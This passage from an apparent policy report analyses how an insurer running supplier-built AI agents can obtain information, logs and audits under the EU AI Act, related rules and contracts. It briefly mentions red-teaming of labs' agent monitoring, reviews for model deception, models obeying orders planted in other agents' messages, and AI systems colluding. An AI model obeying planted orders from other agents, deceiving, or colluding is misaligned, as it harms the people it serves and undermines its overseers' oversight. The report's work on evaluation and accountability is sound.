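| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; limited redactions |
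| Anthropic's middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | No approval needed |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Anthropic's permission needed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site to review internal tests for behaviour such as deception | Plans to report to OpenAI and the public |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. That would at least alert readers if Anthropic misused redactions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short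 of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Some evidence suggests that outside researchers with inside access find faults that a developer has missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result from a three-week exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee.

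These assessors mainly study severe risks inside AI companies, not how a fraud check handles insurers' data. But supplier C's customers could jointly pay for an assessor to examine its servers and test whether claims stay separate. The assessor could report the result to them all without revealing how C calculates its scores. It would have to return regularly, because C updates its product every month and a six-week review could be out of date before it was finished.

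## What law and contracts require providers to disclose and deployers to monitor

Supplier C can refuse to let an assessor in or answer the insurer's questions. The insurer can insist only if its contract or the law gives it that right. Suppose the insurer operates in the European Union, where the AI Act has the most detailed rules on what firms in a supply chain owe each other.

The Act defines "provider" more narrowly than everyday use does. The provider of an AI system is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A firm that builds a system for its own use is therefore both its provider and deployer. Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models, such as supplier B.

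### Is the insurer's system high-risk?

Most of the Act's duties to log, monitor and share information apply only to high-risk systems, so the insurer first has to determine whether its claims system is high-risk. It almost certainly isn't. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026) points out that the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The insurer's agents settle home insurance claims, such as those for burst pipes and broken fences, and don't set premiums. Another entry covers eligibility for benefits, but the European Commission's *Essential Services* describes it as concerning decisions by public authorities.

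A health insurer would be less sure whether the Act covers its agents. Assessing a medical claim isn't pricing, but the agents' findings might affect the customer's next premium. The Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, Hadjistyllis (2026) expects the guidelines to determine which life and health pricing models the Act covers.

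### Duties in force and duties postponed

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national supervision. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date didn't change, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems.

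| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (the Omnibus softened this duty) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| Document general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of systems that talk to people | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
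| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Mainly providers | 2 August 2028 |

For its home claims, the insurer must support its staff's understanding of AI, and whoever counts as the provider of the intake agent must make sure customers know they are writing to a machine. The Act does not currently require the insurer to keep a trace of a claim, but data protection and insurance law still apply.

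### What a model provider must document

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires model providers to prepare two sets of documentation. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can request the full set, which includes the testing process and evaluation results. National authorities can request it through the AI Office. Firms that build the model into an AI system receive a shorter set, which must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

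The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the shorter set to include at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and information on the data used for training and testing. Another item covers how the model interacts with outside hardware or software. Supplier B could describe other agents there, but a paragraph on connecting the model to a database would also satisfy it.

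Nothing on the list requires B to disclose whether its model obeys orders in other agents' messages, how often it drops a restriction at a handoff, or how much notice customers get of a new version. The insurer could argue that a known tendency to obey planted orders counts as a limitation, but it has no clear right to be told. The evaluation results that would show whether the model has this tendency go to the authorities.

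Model providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), covers these two sets of documents. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, signatories identifying risks are asked to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems or to coordinate badly with them. Deployers need to know this too, but signatories report their answers to the AI Office.

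### The right belongs to firms that build

The shorter set of documents is for "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model. A firm that only uses a finished product has no right to them, even if it depends heavily on the model inside. The insurer's right to the documents therefore differs from agent to agent.

| Agents | Insurer's likely role | Who can demand documentation of the model |
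|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup and payment | Provider, because its engineers built them around B's model | The insurer, from B |
| Intake and triage | Unclear, because it configured them on A's platform | Supplier A, and perhaps the insurer |
| Fraud check | Deployer | Supplier C |

Combining the five agents probably also makes the insurer the provider of the whole claims system, since it designed the combination and runs it under its own name. The Act doesn't state whether several connected agents count as one system or several. But as long as the system isn't high-risk, being its provider adds few duties and strengthens the insurer's claim to B's documents. The insurer should therefore ask for those documents as a provider and keep a record of what it built.

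If B refuses, the insurer can complain to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves and explain why they qualify as a provider that builds on the model. The insurer could meet this requirement for the payment agent but not for the model inside the fraud check, which it knows least about.

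### If the fraud score starts to set health premiums

Suppose the insurer starts selling health policies and sets the premiums using supplier C's fraud score, which C sold for checking claims. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The insurer would have to meet the provider's duties for a product whose inner workings it can't see. A firm also takes over as provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system.

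C would have to help. The Omnibus specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This covers much of the interaction documentation the insurer lacks today. However, C does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

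Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This applies to suppliers of models and services as well as finished agents. Suppliers of tools published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

According to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), the provider of a system that combines several agents has to assess them together, but it may not know who supplies all the parts. For example, an agent might query a search engine during a task, and the search company wouldn't know that its search engine had become part of a high-risk system.

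Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts. If each of the insurer's three suppliers relied on two further firms, the insurer would need nine agreements to deal with every firm directly, but only three under his scheme, because each supplier would collect what it needed from the firms behind it. He also argues that a supplier should owe information only if it has a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and only what is necessary for a specific legal duty. The provider could ask for more information about components that have a greater effect on the system's risks.

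The scheme is practical, but a gap in any contract along the chain can weaken it. If A never obtained a right to failure data from the developer of its model, A has nothing to pass on. Schnurr accepts that Article 25 largely does not cover these earlier links and asks for official guidance. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes his paper, and all three could gain from a narrow reading of suppliers' duties. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

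He suggests that a trusted third party could check secret information and report the result. The parties can already arrange this by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need further guidance, because Article 25 frames the duty as owed to the provider.

### Logs, monitoring and incidents in a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Only certain biometric systems have a fixed list of fields. The Act therefore doesn't expressly require a record of each handoff, although it is hard to see how anyone could identify risks in a system of several agents without one. (An earlier section covers what a complete log needs.)

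Article 13 also requires providers to supply instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight and, where relevant, explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

A health insurer that bought a finished pricing system would be its deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* would require the insurer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign competent people to oversee it. If the insurer had reason to think the system presented a risk, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. If the instructions omitted interactions between agents, the insurer would have a poor basis for monitoring those interactions.

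The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. This excludes records on the supplier's servers, which Article 26 gives the deployer no right to see. Six months may be too short, because a customer could easily dispute a premium after that.

If a deployer is a financial institution, such as an insurer, subject to EU rules on internal governance, it meets the monitoring duty by complying with those rules and keeps the logs with the records they already require. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an insurer's monitoring of its agents may then depend on rules written for other kinds of failure.

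The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse "the interaction with other AI systems". The Commission's *Recital 155* extends this analysis to other devices and software. If the five agents counted as separate systems, the provider of each might have to study how it affects the rest. If they counted as one system, this analysis would cover only interactions with outside agents, but the general duty to monitor performance would still cover exchanges among the five.

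The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. It could use the template to ask providers to report on handoffs between agents, whether they count those agents as one system or several.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident to the authorities immediately after establishing that its system caused it, or probably did, and in most cases no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities.

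A failure between agents may go unreported because no supplier recognises it as its own. In the burst-pipe claim, for example, intake and policy lookup would each look correct alone, so the firm that sees the whole trace has to link them to the failure. Different authorities may also supervise different parts of the system. The AI Office supervises some systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group, while most deployers answer to national authorities.

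### Voluntary guidance and AIUC-1

None of the provisions above mentions agents. Other governments have addressed agents directly, but only in non-binding guidance. Singapore launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic AI. The framework advises firms to limit what agents can do, make named people accountable, test agents together as well as separately, and monitor them after release.

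The Australian report by Reid and colleagues is also advisory. It identifies who could act on each risk and which risks no existing organisation can handle, but it makes no policy recommendations. In the United States, NIST announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its research priorities include agent identity.

Buyers can also ask for certification under AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents. The standard requires certified firms to log their systems' processes, actions and outputs, where permitted, so that people can investigate incidents and explain what an agent did.

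| Source | Status | Most relevant provision for several agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with the high-risk duties postponed | Providers of high-risk systems analyse interaction with other AI systems |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers of the most advanced models consider collusion and poor coordination |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Firms test agents together before release |
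| Reid and colleagues | Advisory | Deployers choose controls according to who governs the agents |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary certificate | Certified firms keep logs for investigations |

Singapore's advice is closer to what the insurer needs than anything now binding in the EU, but the insurer can't use it to make supplier C answer a question. An AIUC-1 certificate would be evidence that C keeps logs. The insurer would still need a contract term giving it access to them.

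### Who pays when several suppliers' agents cause a loss

Srinivasan argues that liability rules assume one agent. They expect a person to have authorised a particular system and a court to be able to identify its developer. If company X's agent passes work to Y's, which calls Z's, nobody may have chosen that combination. Three legal doctrines then run into difficulty:

- The rules on component parts assume that somebody selected the components in advance.
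- An employer's liability for its workers, extended to agents, requires a principal who authorised the act.
- Joint liability requires evidence of what each firm contributed, which a court can't get if nobody recorded the handoffs.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If three companies each developed or used the system, all three lose this defence on a plain reading, although Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't settle which of them does. Each company can still dispute that its own agent caused the harm or argue that another company was at fault, and AB 316 has no rule for dividing the loss.

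Joint liability partly fills the gap. In California, a victim can generally collect an entire financial loss from any one of several firms jointly at fault, and the firms then argue over how to split it. The victim still has to show that the chosen firm was at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software released after 9 December 2026, also makes responsible firms jointly liable to an injured person. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a claim that an insurer wrongly refused to pay.

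The insurer's own customers have a simpler legal route, because if the system refuses a valid claim, the insurer owes the money under the policy, whichever agent made the mistake. Srinivasan's doubt about who assembled the system doesn't apply here either, because the insurer chose the five agents and drew the map of permitted links. Her argument is stronger for the repairs agent, which might choose a builder's agent unknown to the insurer.

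The traces matter when the insurer tries to recover its loss from a supplier. Suppose supplier C charges ten cents a claim, which comes to $24,000 a year, and a faulty update gives low scores to 100 fraudulent claims. The insurer pays $1,900 on each and loses $190,000. Even if the insurer can prove from the log that C's update caused the loss, a contract that caps C's liability at one year's fees would limit the recovery to about 13% of the loss.

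Srinivasan proposes compulsory records of every handoff, verifiable identities for agents, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The records would help most, because a court can't apply any liability rule without knowing what passed between the agents. One option for the liability rules is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That would be hard to apply to the triage agent, which the insurer configured on supplier A's platform, because each firm could claim that the other developed it.

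### Six contract terms to ask for

While the law leaves these gaps, the insurer has to fill them by agreement. It could start from the following wording.

| Subject | Draft term | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | "You will give us 30 days' notice before you change the model, prompts or software behind the agent, and keep the old version available for 90 days. For urgent security fixes, you will tell us the same day." | Testing before the change, and replays after it |
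| Logs | "You will keep a record of every task we send for 12 months and give us the record of any task within five working days." | Finding the cause of a failure |
| Behaviour towards other agents | "You will tell us whether the agent can start other agents, how it treats their messages, and which failures you know of." | Choosing tests and alarms |
| Other firms | "You will name every model and every outside firm that handles our data, and tell us before you add one." | Spotting shared models and checking where data goes |
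| Testing | "You will give us a test account, and let an independent assessor check that you keep customers' data separate." | Fault injection and evidence of isolation |
| Incidents | "You will report any incident that affects our tasks within 24 hours, stop work on our data within an hour of our request, and pay for losses from changes you did not announce, up to $250,000." | A fast response, and recovery of more of the loss |

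An EU insurer may already have a legal basis for some of these. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most EU insurers since January 2025, requires their contracts for critical or important technology services to include rights of inspection and audit. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect the service. If the fraud check supports a critical function, the insurer can tell C that it cannot lawfully buy the product without these terms. This requirement is probably more useful to the insurer than anything in the AI Act.

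A small customer may still not get all six. If C had 1,000 customers and each audit took three days of its staff's time, auditing for every customer each year would occupy about 14 full-time employees. C would probably rather lose a $24,000 contract than agree to yearly audits. Supplier A can't promise to keep an old version available for 90 days if the model's developer withdraws that version after 30.

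The insurer should therefore first ask for notice of changes, which C can give to every customer in one email. A list of models and outside firms takes little more work, because C can write it once and publish it. For audits, the insurer can propose an assessor shared with C's other customers. The AI Office may also publish model terms for high-risk systems. A small customer could propose those terms for a system that isn't high-risk, since a supplier that has already accepted them elsewhere has less reason to refuse.

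The liability term will be the hardest to get. If C refuses it, the insurer can reduce its possible loss by lowering the limit on claims it pays based on C's score alone. With a $500 limit, 100 fraudulent claims could cost at most $50,000 before a person saw any of them, but handlers would have to review many more honest claims.
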